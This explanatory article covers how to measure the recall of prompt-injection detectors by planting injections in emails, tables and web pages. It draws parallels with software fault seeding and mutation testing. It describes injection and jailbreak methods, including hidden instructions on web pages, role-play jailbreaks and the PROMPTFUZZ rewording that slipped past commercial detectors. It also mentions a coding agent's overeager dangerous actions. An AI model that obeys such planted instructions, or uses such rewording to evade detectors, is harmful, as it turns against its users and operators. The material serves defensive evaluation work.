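# Measuring the recall of prompt-injection detectors with planted injections

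## Prompt-injection detectors and why their recall is hard to measure

A prompt-injection detector is a program that checks text before a language model acts on it and flags any that appears to contain unauthorised instructions. Companies put detectors in front of chatbots, email assistants and coding tools because a language model cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the material it should only process. An application usually joins the operator's instructions, the user's request and any documents into one text, so anyone who can write part of that text can try to give the model instructions.

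A detector's recall is the share of real attacks that it flags. Recall is one of the numbers operators most want to know, but they cannot calculate it from their logs, because missed attacks look like ordinary text. Researchers therefore plant attacks in test material and count how many the detector flags. Software engineers plant bugs in programs for a similar purpose and call the practice fault seeding.

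### Injections and jailbreaks

A prompt injection is text that tries to make a language model follow instructions its user or operator did not give. In a direct injection, the attacker is the person using the system, such as a customer who tells a shop's support chatbot to ignore the shop's instructions and write a poem about the sea. In an indirect injection, the attacker places the text in something the model will read later, such as an email, a web page or the output of a software tool. In 2026, Google searched the public web for such text and found a page with an invisible line telling any AI system that read it to change its tone of voice.

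A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model break its own safety rules. For example, a user might ask the model to play a character who has no rules, hoping it will answer a question it would normally refuse. An injection may break no safety rule, as when it asks for a poem about the sea, so *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, which target the model's safety training, from injections, which subvert the task that the application set.

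There is no settled usage of the term "prompt injection". The US standards agency, NIST (2025), sorts attacks mainly by who carries them out. Direct injections and jailbreaks both count as "direct prompting attacks" by the main user, while indirect injections come from a third party, often with the user as victim. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, objected to a NIST report that classed jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. The distinction matters in practice because a detector trained for one task can do badly at the other. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) compared detectors on systems that fetch documents for a model to answer from. Llama Guard 3 1B, a general safety classifier, did about as well as random guessing, flagging 43.7% of the attacks and 45.9% of the harmless inputs.

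### Where the detector sits

In the simplest arrangement, the detector scores each input, blocks what it classes as an attack and forwards the rest unchanged. Jacob and colleagues distinguish between screening by an application's developer, which covers only that application's queries, and screening by the company that runs the model, which covers everyone's. The company's task is harder because it also handles an enormous volume of ordinary chat, where injections hardly ever occur and every false alarm blocks someone who did nothing wrong.

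Agents need screening at more points. An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools, for instance to search a mailbox or open a web page. Each tool's output goes back into the model's input. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the detector screens every tool output before the agent receives it. If the detector flags an output, the system either drops it or stops and asks a human. Either way, a false alarm keeps the agent from completing the user's task.

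Some systems let flagged inputs through with a warning or annotation. Microsoft's Prompt Shields, a commercial detector that covers both user prompts and documents, lets operators choose between blocking a flagged input and only annotating it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a detector that scans file contents, web pages and other tool outputs for a coding agent. The agent still receives flagged output, but with a warning to treat it as suspect and return to the user's request. A false alarm does less harm under that design, so an operator can use a more sensitive detector.

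### Rules, small classifiers and prompted models

The oldest kind of detector uses a list of patterns and flags any text that contains a listed phrase or something close to it. Such rules are fast and rarely wrong when they flag something, but they miss many attacks because attackers can word the same instruction in many ways. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) tested 75 hand-written patterns and found that 99.2% of the inputs they flagged were attacks, but that they flagged only 14.1% of the attacks.

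Most current detectors are small classifiers. Developers make them by further training a compact language model on examples that people or programs have labelled as attacks or as harmless. The fifteen detectors in Liu's comparison range from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than the models they protect. A classifier scores text using whatever features distinguished the two sets of examples in training, and those features can be quite shallow. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained a simple classifier on counts of words and word pairs. The terms that pushed its score furthest towards "attack" included "tool", "internal", "disregard" and "system", and such words are also common in harmless manuals for system administrators.

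The remaining approach is to prompt a general-purpose language model to detect injections. Liu gave two such models, with seven and eight billion parameters, the user's request and one tool output, and asked whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. The score was the probability of the answer "Yes" relative to "No". A prompted model can use the user's purpose, which a pattern list cannot, but it needs far more computation per input.

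### Recall, false alarms and the threshold

Any test of a detector sorts its inputs into four groups, according to whether they carry an injection and whether the detector flags them. Suppose an agent receives 10,000 tool outputs in a week and ten of them carry an injection. The detector flags 80% of the injected outputs and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it | Total |
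|---|---|---|---|
| Injected | 8 (true positives) | 2 (false negatives) | 10 |
| Harmless | about 100 (false positives) | about 9,890 (true negatives) | 9,990 |

The top row gives recall, which is 8 out of 10, or 80%. The bottom row gives the false-positive rate (FPR), which is about 100 out of 9,990, or 1%. The first column gives precision, the share of flagged inputs that really are attacks, which is 8 out of about 108, or roughly 7%. About 13 of every 14 alarms are therefore false, even though the detector's recall and FPR look respectable.

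The culprit is rarity. If $r$ is recall, $f$ the false-positive rate and $\pi$ the share of inputs that carry an injection, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

When $\pi$ is one in a thousand, even a small $f$ can produce far more false alarms than true detections. Shire and Kim calculated that their best classifier's precision would fall from 89.3% with one injection for every nine harmless inputs to 7.0% with one for every 999. Precision measured on a test set in which half the inputs are attacks is therefore a poor guide to precision on live traffic. Recall and FPR carry over better because each is calculated from only one row of the table, provided the inputs in that row are of the same kind as in live traffic.

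Recall on its own is just as easy to inflate, because a detector that flags everything has a recall of 100%. In the comparison of document-fetching systems, a classifier from the company ProtectAI caught 88.8% of attacks and Meta's Prompt-Guard-86M caught 90.0%. But ProtectAI's classifier flagged 7% of the harmless inputs, while Meta's flagged 69%, including most of the ordinary documentation and how-to text. At those rates, ProtectAI's would raise about 700 false alarms on the 9,990 harmless outputs in the example, and Meta's about 6,900.

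Both rates depend on the threshold, the score above which the detector flags an input. Lowering it catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. Comparing detectors at their default thresholds therefore measures both how well each one separates attacks from harmless text and where its developers set the threshold, which can vary widely. Shire and Kim trained the same classifier five times, changing only the random starting point, and the threshold that scored best on their tuning data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

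Evaluators deal with this by choosing a false-positive rate (FPR) first. They set the threshold so that the detector flags, say, 1% of harmless inputs, and report the recall at that threshold as "recall at 1% FPR". The limit has to be low because attacks are rare, as Jacob and colleagues argued. In the example above, a limit of 0.1% would give about ten false alarms and eight caught attacks if recall stayed the same, and a person could plausibly check them all. Summary scores that average over every possible threshold can hide a failure at these low false-positive rates. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) therefore separates ranking quality, meaning whether attacks tend to score above harmless prompts, from the quality of decisions to allow or block under a limit on false positives.

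A detector's advertised 1% false-alarm rate is always measured on a particular collection of harmless text. One of Shire and Kim's classifiers flagged about 1.2% of the ordinary harmless prompts in their test, but 31.4% of the harmless prompts on security topics, which they took from public collections. They chose the security prompts to be difficult, so the 31.4% does not predict the false-alarm rate in any real system. But an operator whose users write about computer security would not get the advertised 1% without raising the detector's threshold, which would lower its recall.

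### Why live logs do not give recall

At the end of the week, the operator in the example has about 108 flagged outputs. Someone can review them, find the eight real attacks and calculate the precision. The two missed attacks are among the about 9,892 outputs that the detector passed, and nothing distinguishes them from the rest. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) points out that a missed attack's low score makes the miss worse, because the rest of the system treats the score as evidence that the input is safe.

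Reading a random sample of the passed outputs helps very little, because a sample of a thousand would have only about a one-in-five chance of including at least one of the two attacks. Missed attacks also don't reliably cause damage that would reveal them. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) ran 5,200 trials of injections on 13 language models, and the models obeyed at most 8% of the time. If the detector misses an injection and the model then doesn't obey it, the miss still counts against recall but leaves no trace.

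One could instead collect real attacks from elsewhere and run the detector on those. Khodayari and colleagues went through 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly one affected page for every 124,000 addresses. Machine-learning methods were too expensive at that scale, so their own detector searched for 3,963 phrases, and they reviewed the 27,860 matches by hand. They therefore missed any injection that used none of those phrases. Google's sweep also began with pattern matching, and Google concedes that it might miss uncommon wording. Such collections are valuable, but they contain only attacks that a phrase search can find, so recall measured on them will be too high for any detector that relies on similar phrases.

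Planting injections removes the uncertainty about the right answer. The evaluator inserts an injection into an ordinary document, page or tool output (the host text) and records its location. A careful evaluator also keeps a matched control, an otherwise identical copy without the injection, to check whether the detector responded to the planted text or to something in the host. The evaluator can then fill in all four cells of the table.

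Measured recall can also depend on how a test counts cases where the detector gives no usable answer. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a test built on web pages, defines recall as the fraction of injected pages that the detector flags, but generally excludes cases where a model fails, refuses or gives a malformed answer. Suppose a prompted model flags 80 of 100 injected pages and refuses to answer on ten. Its recall is 80% if refusals count as misses, 89% if they are excluded, and 90% if they count as flags.

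### How far to trust a count

Suppose a detector catches 90 of 100 planted injections. Its recall on injections of that kind need not be exactly 90%, because another hundred would have given a somewhat different count. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty. For an observed share $\hat p$ of $n$ cases, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, its ends are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

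If a detector catches 90 of 100 planted injections, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is about 83% to 94%. Two detectors that score 88% and 92% on 100 injections may well be equally good. With 900 caught out of 1,000, the interval narrows to about 88% to 92%.

The formula assumes that cases are independent, but planted injections often are not. An evaluator may write ten attacks and reword each one ten times. If the detector treats all the rewordings of an attack alike, the test effectively has ten cases rather than a hundred, and detecting nine of them gives an interval of about 60% to 98%. Real injections also cluster. Khodayari and colleagues traced 95% of theirs to 54 templates. Shire and Kim keep all paraphrases of one source example on the same side of the split between training and test data, so a detector isn't tested on paraphrases of its training examples. But they compute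 their confidence intervals by resampling individual examples, and 39% of the injections in their main test are derived from templates, so the true uncertainty is probably greater than the intervals suggest.

The same problem affects the harmless inputs in a test, where it is harder to notice. With 500 harmless inputs, the five highest scores determine the 1% false-positive threshold, and one unusual document among them can change the reported recall.

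### Three questions for every planted test

A larger sample does not fix problems with the planted injections themselves, which may not resemble real ones. Google's sweep found mostly pranks, attempts to promote a business and notices to keep AI systems away, with few attempts at data theft and little sophistication. About 70% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were in parts of a page that a browser does not display. A test made of elaborate data thefts in visible text might be a sensible way to prepare for future attacks, but its recall figure does not measure how well a detector would have caught the injections these studies found.

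*Confidently Wrong* argues that tests for indirect injection should place the instruction inside a host document, because attacks arrive in that form, and that scoring the bare instruction measures something else. The host document alone can also confuse a detector, as when Prompt-Guard-86M raises false alarms on how-to text.

Measured recall will be too high if planted injections are easier to detect than real ones, and too low if they are harder, but an evaluator can't tell which from the test alone. Anthropic reports a related case involving a different classifier, which screens its coding agent's own actions for danger. That classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. The Wilson interval for the real miss rate is about 9% to 30%, which excludes 5.7%. The real cases involved an overeager agent and the synthetic ones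 deliberate leaks, so the gap may come from the kind of action rather than from its being synthetic. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator would need real and synthetic examples of the same kind of action, and Anthropic had only 52 real examples of any kind.

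## Fault seeding and mutation testing in software

Judging a search by what it finds was difficult long before language models existed. In the 1950s the US Air Force began building SAGE, a network of radar stations and computers for detecting enemy bombers. Its operators spent long shifts at screens on which an unidentified aircraft almost never appeared. An operator who reported nothing all day might have been watching carefully, or might have stopped paying attention hours earlier.

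One remedy was to put artificial aircraft on radar screens. *SAGE System*, an undated guide to the network's software, describes programs that prepared simulated radar inputs for training, and a simulator that was a permanent part of the operational system, used for testing and training. System Development Corporation's *STP* (1961), a film for the Air Force's Air Defense Command, shows a simulated air-defence exercise for radar crews, run with a simulator based on a film projector.

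In *The psychology of computer programming*, Weinberg (1971) wrote that tests of radar operators had shown they needed a certain number of artificial events to stay alert. Because the system produced those events, it could also measure how well each operator was doing. Weinberg proposed a similar system for programmers, which he called "bebugging". It would put random errors into a program, record where they were and hide the record from the programmer. The rate at which the programmer found these errors would then give an estimate of the rate for unknown ones. Weinberg mainly wanted to train programmers and cure them of overconfidence, since a programmer who knows that someone else has planted errors can't assume the code is clean.

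Weinberg also conceded that planted bugs imitate real bugs less well than planted aircraft imitate real aircraft. An aircraft on a radar screen is a moving point of light, and a computer can draw a false one from the same kind of data. Real bugs often come from programmers misunderstanding what the code should do, and a random change to the code may look nothing like them. Like bugs, prompt injections are harder to imitate than aircraft on a radar screen, because attackers choose their own aims, wording and hiding places.

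### Mills's estimate of the faults that remain

Harlan Mills of IBM wanted to know how many bugs were left in a program, and in 1972 he turned fault seeding into a statistical method. If testers find a certain share of the planted faults, and real faults are just as easy to find, then they have probably found about the same share of the real ones. Hence

$$\text{real faults} = \text{real faults found} \times \frac{\text{faults seeded}}{\text{seeded faults found}}.$$

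Suppose someone plants 100 faults in a program, and a tester who doesn't know where they are finds 60 of them, along with 30 real faults. The tester has caught 60% of the planted faults, so the 30 real ones should be 60% of all the real faults. That implies 50 real faults, of which 20 are still hidden.

If real faults are only half as easy to find as the planted ones, the tester has caught 30% of them, so the true total is 100 and 70 are still hidden. If real faults are easier to find and the tester has caught 90% of them, only about three remain. The tester would see the same counts in all three cases, 60 planted faults and 30 real ones, and couldn't tell from them which case applied.

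Recall measured on planted injections applies to real attacks only under the same assumption, that planted and real injections are equally likely to be caught. If real injections are half as likely to be caught, a detector with a measured recall of 60% catches 30% of real attacks.

Mills's arithmetic resembles a method for estimating the size of a wild animal population. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report by the Polytechnic Institute of New York for the US Air Force, credits him with the seeding idea and sets out the parallel. A biologist tags and releases some fish, then later catches a second sample. If a fifth of that sample have tags, the biologist infers that the tagged fish were about a fifth of the population. The same method can be applied to software without planting faults. Two people debug the same program independently, and the errors that both of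 them find correspond to the tagged fish in the second sample.

If the first person finds $t$ errors, the second finds $s$, and $c$ errors are on both lists, the estimated total is $st/c$. In the report's example, a program has 100 errors, the first person finds 20 and the second finds 25. With five errors in common, the estimate is 100. With six it is 83, and with four it is 125, so a difference of one shared error changes the estimate substantially. To illustrate seeding, the report treats 20 of the 100 errors as planted. If the tester finds 25 errors, including six planted ones, the estimated total is again 83. Subtracting the 20 planted errors gives an estimate of 63 real errors, when there are actually 80.

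The report works out the role of chance by comparing the errors to balls in an urn, with $t$ red balls among $N$. A blindfolded person draws $s$ balls, and the probability that exactly $c$ of them are red is

$$P(c) = \frac{\binom{t}{c}\binom{N-t}{s-c}}{\binom{N}{s}}.$$

In the example, $c$ is between three and seven in about 85% of draws. The estimate is 167 errors when $c$ is three and 71 when it is seven. The report gives a modified estimate, $(s+1)(t+1)/(c+1) - 1$, which is defined even when the lists have nothing in common. It also recommends combining several trials.

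More planted faults or more trials reduce chance error, but they don't help if real faults are harder to find than planted ones. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* starts from "the rash assumption that basically the process works" and then discusses how it might fail. It reports a general impression, backed by little hard data, that any debugger would quickly find some errors while others were consistently hard to find. If the difficulty lies in the errors themselves, two debuggers both find the easy ones, so their lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. Using different techniques has the opposite effect, since the lists then overlap too little and the estimate is too high, but nobody knew which effect was larger.

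The report's other two models sort errors into categories of difficulty. This helps if people can place each error they find in the right category. It can't help much with a category in which they have found no real errors, because Mills's formula multiplies by the number of real errors found, so its estimate for that category is zero however many errors it holds.

### Mutation testing

Seeding a program by hand is slow, and two people asked to plant realistic bugs will plant different ones. Mutation testing, proposed in the 1970s, instead uses fixed rules called mutation operators to make small changes to a program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. Each changed copy is called a mutant. The tester runs the program's existing tests on every mutant. The tests "kill" a mutant if at least one of them detects the change; otherwise, the mutant survives.

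The lecture notes *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* use a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. It returns `a` if `a < b` and `b` otherwise. Changing the comparison to `a > b` produces a mutant that returns the larger number. Deleting the comparison and the statement that depends on it produces a mutant that always returns `b`.

Suppose the only test supplies 2 and 1, in that order, and expects the answer 1. The mutant with the reversed comparison returns 2, so the test kills it. The mutant that always returns `b` survives because `b` happens to be the smaller number, which reveals a gap in the tests. A second test that supplies 1 and 2, in that order, kills it.

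The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill, leaving out any that aren't really faulty. The score here is one out of two, or 50%, with one test and 100% with both. It measures a set of tests in the same way that recall on planted injections measures a detector.

Mutants that aren't faulty are a significant problem in mutation testing. Changing `a < b` to `a <= b` in the example affects which number the function returns only when the two are equal, so the result is always the same. No test can kill this kind of mutant, which is called an equivalent mutant. If a tester counted it as a fault, a set of tests that killed every other mutant would score only 67%. For a detector, the nearest counterpart is a planted instruction that doesn't work as an attack.

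No program can decide, for every mutant, whether it is equivalent to the original. Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, cite a range of 4% to 39% for the share of mutants that are equivalent. At the top of that range, tests that killed every non-equivalent mutant would score 61% if nobody removed the equivalent ones. By contrast, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, regard the share as typically negligible and leave equivalent mutants in their calculation.

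Language models can now do part of the sorting. Shu and colleagues tested 13 of them on 3,302 Java and 1,088 C pairs, each containing an original piece of code and a mutant. The language-model methods beat ten older techniques on F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number. The best results came from models that they had trained further on labelled pairs rather than only prompted. Even a good classifier makes mistakes, so some uncertainty about the right answers remains.

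### Whether mutants behave like real faults

In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) knew of no earlier study that had directly compared artificial faults with real ones. They used eight C programs. One, Space, came from the European Space Agency and had 38 real faults that were corrected during testing and use. The other seven were much smaller and had 132 faults between them, written by hand by ten people who tried to make them as realistic as possible.

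Andrews and colleagues applied four kinds of mutation operator to every line of code they could. For each program, they drew 5,000 random sets of 100 tests from a large pool and calculated the share of mutants and the share of real or hand-written faults that each set detected. They concluded that mutants were similar to real faults, but hand-written faults seemed harder to detect. The people who wrote those faults were trying to be realistic but had apparently made them too hard to detect, so tests judged on them would have looked less effective than they were.

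The evidence has two weak points. Only Space had real faults and only the other programs had hand-written ones, so the two kinds of fault could be compared only by comparing each with mutants, across programs of very different size. Andrews and colleagues also had no practical way to identify equivalent mutants, so they treated any mutant that survived the whole test pool as equivalent, which they called a good enough approximation. But this would also discard non-equivalent mutants that none of the tests could detect, making the remaining mutants look easier to catch.

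Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, used many more real faults. They began with 1,179 changes that developers of five open-source Java programs had marked as bug fixes. They dropped changes that would not compile, that fixed a fault they could not reproduce with a test, or that they could not separate from other changes to the code. This left 357 faults.

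For each of 357 real faults, Just and colleagues built pairs of test suites that differed by one test, the one that exposed the fault. They then checked whether that test also killed mutants that the rest of the suite had missed. If it did, the fault was "coupled" to those mutants, meaning that tests good enough to catch the mutants would tend to catch the fault as well. They found that 73% of the faults were coupled to mutants made with common operators, and another 10% needed a new or stronger operator. They regarded the remaining 17% as beyond the reach of mutation testing.

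A test suite that runs more of a program's code tends to find more faults of every kind, which could make mutants look like better stand-ins for real faults than they are. Just and colleagues allowed for this. In 258 of their 480 pairs, the extra test did not increase the share of statements the suite ran. Suites that killed more mutants still tended to detect more real faults, and this relationship was stronger than the one between code coverage and real faults.

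That is good evidence for using mutants to compare two test suites, but it doesn't justify reading the mutation score as the share of real faults a suite would find. For example, a suite that kills 80% of mutants might detect 50% of real faults, and one that kills 90% might detect 60%. The mutation scores would rank the suites correctly but overstate each one's real detection rate by 30 percentage points.

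*How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) compared 32,002 mutants from 31 operators with 144 real faults. About 51% of the faults had at least one strongly coupled mutant, but only about 10% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a real fault. Most of the mutants in an ordinary mutation score therefore have no close counterpart among the faults in the study. An evaluator could change the score a great deal by choosing different operators, without changing the tests.

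The real faults in these experiments are also a selected group. Andrews and colleagues used faults that somebody had corrected, and Just and colleagues used faults that developers had fixed and a test could reproduce. Mills wanted to count the bugs that nobody had found, which can't appear in such a collection. The web injections that Khodayari and colleagues found by phrase search have a similar limit.

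### Faults written by language models

Rule-based operators change one symbol or statement at a time, regardless of the code's purpose. Language models can introduce mistakes that look more like a programmer's. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a model changed a request for the number of rows in a table to one for the number of columns. The changed code is still valid and works whenever the table is square.

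Wang and colleagues produced such mutants by searching 130,000 past bugs for ones similar to the code at hand and giving them to the model as examples. They also trained models on 13,760 mutants that earlier work had linked to real bugs. They tested the method on 1,991 other real Java bugs. The tests that exposed these bugs also detected the generated mutants in 92.61% of cases, compared with 57.86% for mutants from an earlier method that used language models.

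That measure says little about how closely a mutant matches its bug, so Wang and colleagues also compared the sets of tests that failed on each. If $F_m$ is the set of tests that fail on the mutant and $F_b$ the set that fail on the bug, their similarity is

$$\frac{|F_m \cap F_b|}{\sqrt{|F_m| \times |F_b|}}.$$

Suppose a bug makes four tests fail, a mutant makes nine fail, and three tests fail on both. The similarity is 3 divided by 6 (the square root of 4 × 9), or 50%. The new method's mutants averaged 38.44%, up from 25.61% for the earlier method, so they came closer to real bugs but typically still had quite different effects.

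Mutants can be designed to be both realistic and hard to detect, but these aims can conflict. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) showed language models a short program and its existing tests, and asked for a subtle bug that would pass all of them. They then used a much larger set of hidden tests to check whether the result was a genuine fault. This avoids much of the difficulty with equivalent mutants, since a mutant that fails a hidden test must behave differently from the original program.

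Kiele and colleagues used 542 programming problems from two public collections. On these, when the models could see the existing tests, 87.7% and 79.1% of the mutants passed those tests and failed a hidden one. The figures were 12.2% and 23.0% when the models could not see the tests, and 4.4% and 5.7% for a rule-based tool. The method is an efficient way to find weaknesses in a set of tests, but it would be a poor way to estimate how many ordinary bugs the tests catch, because the models chose bugs that the tests would miss. Using these bugs as the seeded faults in Mills's formula would produce a huge estimate of hidden bugs for almost any program.

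Similar overall detection rates can also hide differences in the kind of fault. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared faults from two language models with faults from a rule-based tool, planted in the same 37 functions of OpenStack, a system for running cloud computing services. When the services ran, the rule-based faults caused a visible failure or an error that the study's checks could detect in 19 cases, and the models' faults did so in 18 and 22.

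With only 37 functions, those counts are too close to separate the three sources, but the kinds of failure differed. On the 20 functions in OpenStack's computing service, the rule-based tool caused one crash that stopped a service from starting, while the two models caused six and five. The rule-based tool caused seven silent failures, where an operation reported success but left something broken, while the models caused two and four. An engineer who tested a monitoring system only with the models' faults would have seen more startup crashes and fewer silent failures than with the rule-based tool's faults.

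### Rewording injections

Mutation also entered prompt-injection testing through fuzzing, a related technique. Fuzzing runs a program on large numbers of altered inputs and checks for failures, which reveal faults in the program. Mutation testing instead alters the program to find out how good its tests are.

Yu, Shao and colleagues (2024) applied fuzzing to language models in *PROMPTFUZZ*. They started with human-written injections and had GPT-3.5-turbo reword them without changing their meaning. They tried each new version on a target model protected by defensive instructions, kept the versions that worked and reworded those again. Because they were mainly testing the target model, they measured the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model followed the injected instructions.

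The tests tried either to extract a secret that the model was supposed to keep or to make the model produce a particular phrase. The best reworded prompt succeeded against 64.9% of the defences in the extraction tests and 75.3% in the phrase tests, compared with 35.3% and 52.7% for the next-best automatic method. Rewording could evidently make a mediocre attack much better, at least against the models of 2024.

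Those numbers don't measure recall, but Yu and colleagues also ran a small test on two unnamed commercial detection services. They took the 20 most successful prompts from each of several groups and counted how many each service missed. Some of the prompts had been the most successful against the ordinary target model, and others against a version the researchers had trained to resist injections. Each service's recall is 100% minus the share of prompts it missed.

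| Prompts | Extraction, service 1 | Extraction, service 2 | Set phrase, service 1 | Set phrase, service 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, best against the ordinary model | 100% | 90% | 75% | 95% |
| Original, best against the resistant model | 100% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Reworded, best against the ordinary model | 95% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Reworded, best against the resistant model | 10% | 60% | 30% | 55% |

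Rewording alone did not make the prompts harder to detect. The two services caught nearly all the reworded prompts that Yu and colleagues had developed against the ordinary model, and in three of the four comparisons they did at least as well on these as on the originals. Recall fell sharply only for the prompts developed against the resistant model. Yu and colleagues suggest, but did not separately test, that the resistant model forced the search towards stealthier prompts, which the detectors also missed.

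Each cell covers only 20 prompts, so the 95% Wilson interval for the lowest figure, two caught out of 20, runs from about 3% to 30%. The interval should be wider still if several prompts were derived from the same original. The fall is too large to attribute to chance, even with so few prompts, but the exact recall is uncertain. Yu and colleagues also submitted only attacks, so the test gives no false-positive rate.

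A reworded injection that keeps its original meaning should still be flagged, so testers don't have to label it again. Yu and colleagues had some further evidence that their prompts were still injections, because they selected ones that had already worked against a model. That selection also makes their recall figures hard to apply elsewhere. An attacker who copies an old prompt from a website hasn't done a similar search for prompts that work, so a detector that caught 10% of the prompts developed against the resistant model might still catch most of that attacker's attempts.

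## Instructions inserted into emails and tables

An indirect injection reaches a detector inside other content, such as an email or a table, so a test needs host texts as well as attacks. The easiest way to get both is to write a few of each and combine them. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) does this to test an open-source detector called prompt-shield. Its test set places each of five blatant injections, such as a demand for an administrator's password, in each of six document templates, including a financial report, a team email and a research paper. This gives 30 injected documents. Another 50 documents use the same templates with a harmless passage in the middle.

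The detector's pattern rules flagged 24 of the 30 injected documents, a recall of 80%, and none of the harmless ones. Adding either of two new techniques raised recall to 100%, still without false alarms. One technique compares the text with known attacks and allows for synonyms, and the other checks for abrupt changes in writing style.

If the 30 injected documents were independent cases, catching 24 of them would give a 95% Wilson interval of about 63% to 90%. But there are only five kinds of injection, and the rules may have missed one kind in all six templates, which would account for the six misses. In that case the result amounts to four catches out of five, and the interval is about 38% to 96%.

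Munirathinam also built the set knowing what the two new techniques measured, and later tried a second set of 50 documents to see how much this mattered. These were also filled in from templates, and 30 carried injections in the same tone as the surrounding text. On its own, the style technique caught none of the 30 and flagged two of the 20 harmless documents. The rules and both techniques together caught 22, a recall of 73% with a false-positive rate of 10%. They caught all 18 injections that tried to steal data, change the model's role or misuse a tool, but only four of the 12 that tried to override instructions or extract the system prompt, so the overall recall depends on the mix of attacks.

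### How BIPIA is built

*Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2023) used the same principle on a much larger scale. Its test set, BIPIA, takes its host texts from existing sources. It has 100 real emails, 1,000 news articles and 1,000 tables, all with questions to answer; another 1,000 articles to summarise; and 100 faulty Python programs with solutions from Stack Overflow.

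Yi and colleagues defined 30 types of attack for text and 20 for code, with five instructions of each type. Some of the text attacks give the model an unrelated job, such as analysing the sentiment of a passage. Others spoil the answer to the user's question, for instance by asking for it in a cipher or emoji. The rest have a specific aim, such as advertising or fraud. The code attacks ask for malicious code that spies on the user or damages the system.

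Half of the attack types are for training and half for testing. Each instruction is inserted into each host text in three separate prompts, once at the start, once in the middle and once at the end. For emails, 50 host texts, 75 instructions and three positions make 11,250 test prompts. The five tasks together have 86,250 test prompts, but these contain only 400 different host texts and 125 different instructions. A recall figure from the full test set is therefore much less certain than one from 86,250 independent prompts would be.

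Yi and colleagues built BIPIA to test the models that read the documents. The 25 models of the time that they tested followed about 12% of the planted instructions on average, and GPT-4 followed 31%. Instructions at the end of the host text worked best. Researchers who use BIPIA to test detectors make their own selections from it. Liu inserts four randomly drawn instructions into each email, table or code host at varying positions, while *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) puts instructions only at the end, so two recall figures "on BIPIA" may come from quite different tests.

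### A threshold carried from prompts to documents

In *Confidently Wrong*, Md Anas Biswas used part of BIPIA to study distribution shift, a difference between the data used to tune a detector and the data used to test it. For example, an operator might choose a threshold using ordinary user prompts and then apply the detector to emails. Biswas tested three published classifiers: the second version of ProtectAI's, and the 86-million-parameter and 22-million-parameter versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. As a fourth detector, Biswas prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, to say whether the input contained an injection.

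Biswas set each detector's threshold on 399 harmless direct prompts so that it flagged 1% of them, or about four. On a scale from 0 to 1, the three classifiers' thresholds were 0.028, 0.004 and 0.021. Biswas kept these thresholds for every other collection, including 396 jailbreaks and 210 BIPIA emails and tables with an instruction added at the end. In 60 of the emails and tables, the instruction concerned a scam or misinformation ("harmful"). In the other 150, it changed the form of the model's answer, for example by asking for reversed text or another language ("behaviour-changing"). The harmless inputs for both groups were the same 778 BIPIA documents without injections.

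The paper gives miss rates, which the table converts to recall. Each cell shows recall first and then the false-positive rate.

| Detector | Direct | Jailbreak | Harmful indirect | Behaviour-changing indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI, version 2 | 45.2% / 1.0% | 86.4% / 1.3% | 35.0% / 39.7% | 30.7% / 39.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 46.8% / 1.0% | 99.0% / 16.6% | 78.3% / 14.5% | 30.7% / 14.5% |
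| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 16.3% / 1.0% | 91.7% / 19.6% | 10.0% / 2.7% | 3.3% / 2.7% |
| Prompted Qwen model | 68.8% / 1.0% | 91.9% / 8.8% | 53.3% / 0.1% | 19.5% / 0.1% |

All four detectors were good at catching jailbreaks and did worst on behaviour-changing injections. But false-positive rates also varied, so comparing recall across a row can mislead. ProtectAI's classifier did worse than chance on behaviour-changing injections, flagging 30.7% of the documents that contained them and 39.7% of the clean ones.

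Biswas also reset the classifiers' thresholds so that each flagged 1% of the clean BIPIA documents. ProtectAI's recall then fell to 1.7% on harmful injections and 0.7% on behaviour-changing ones. The larger Prompt Guard's recall fell from 78.3% to 31.7% on harmful injections and from 30.7% to 4.0% on behaviour-changing ones. Its apparently good result on scams and misinformation had depended on a false-positive rate more than fourteen times the intended rate.

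The prompted model scored a randomly chosen document with a behaviour-changing injection above a randomly chosen clean one about 91% of the time. Its problem was instead the threshold, which came from direct prompts and was too strict for documents, flagging only 0.1% of the clean ones. A lower threshold would have raised recall, though Biswas does not report by how much.

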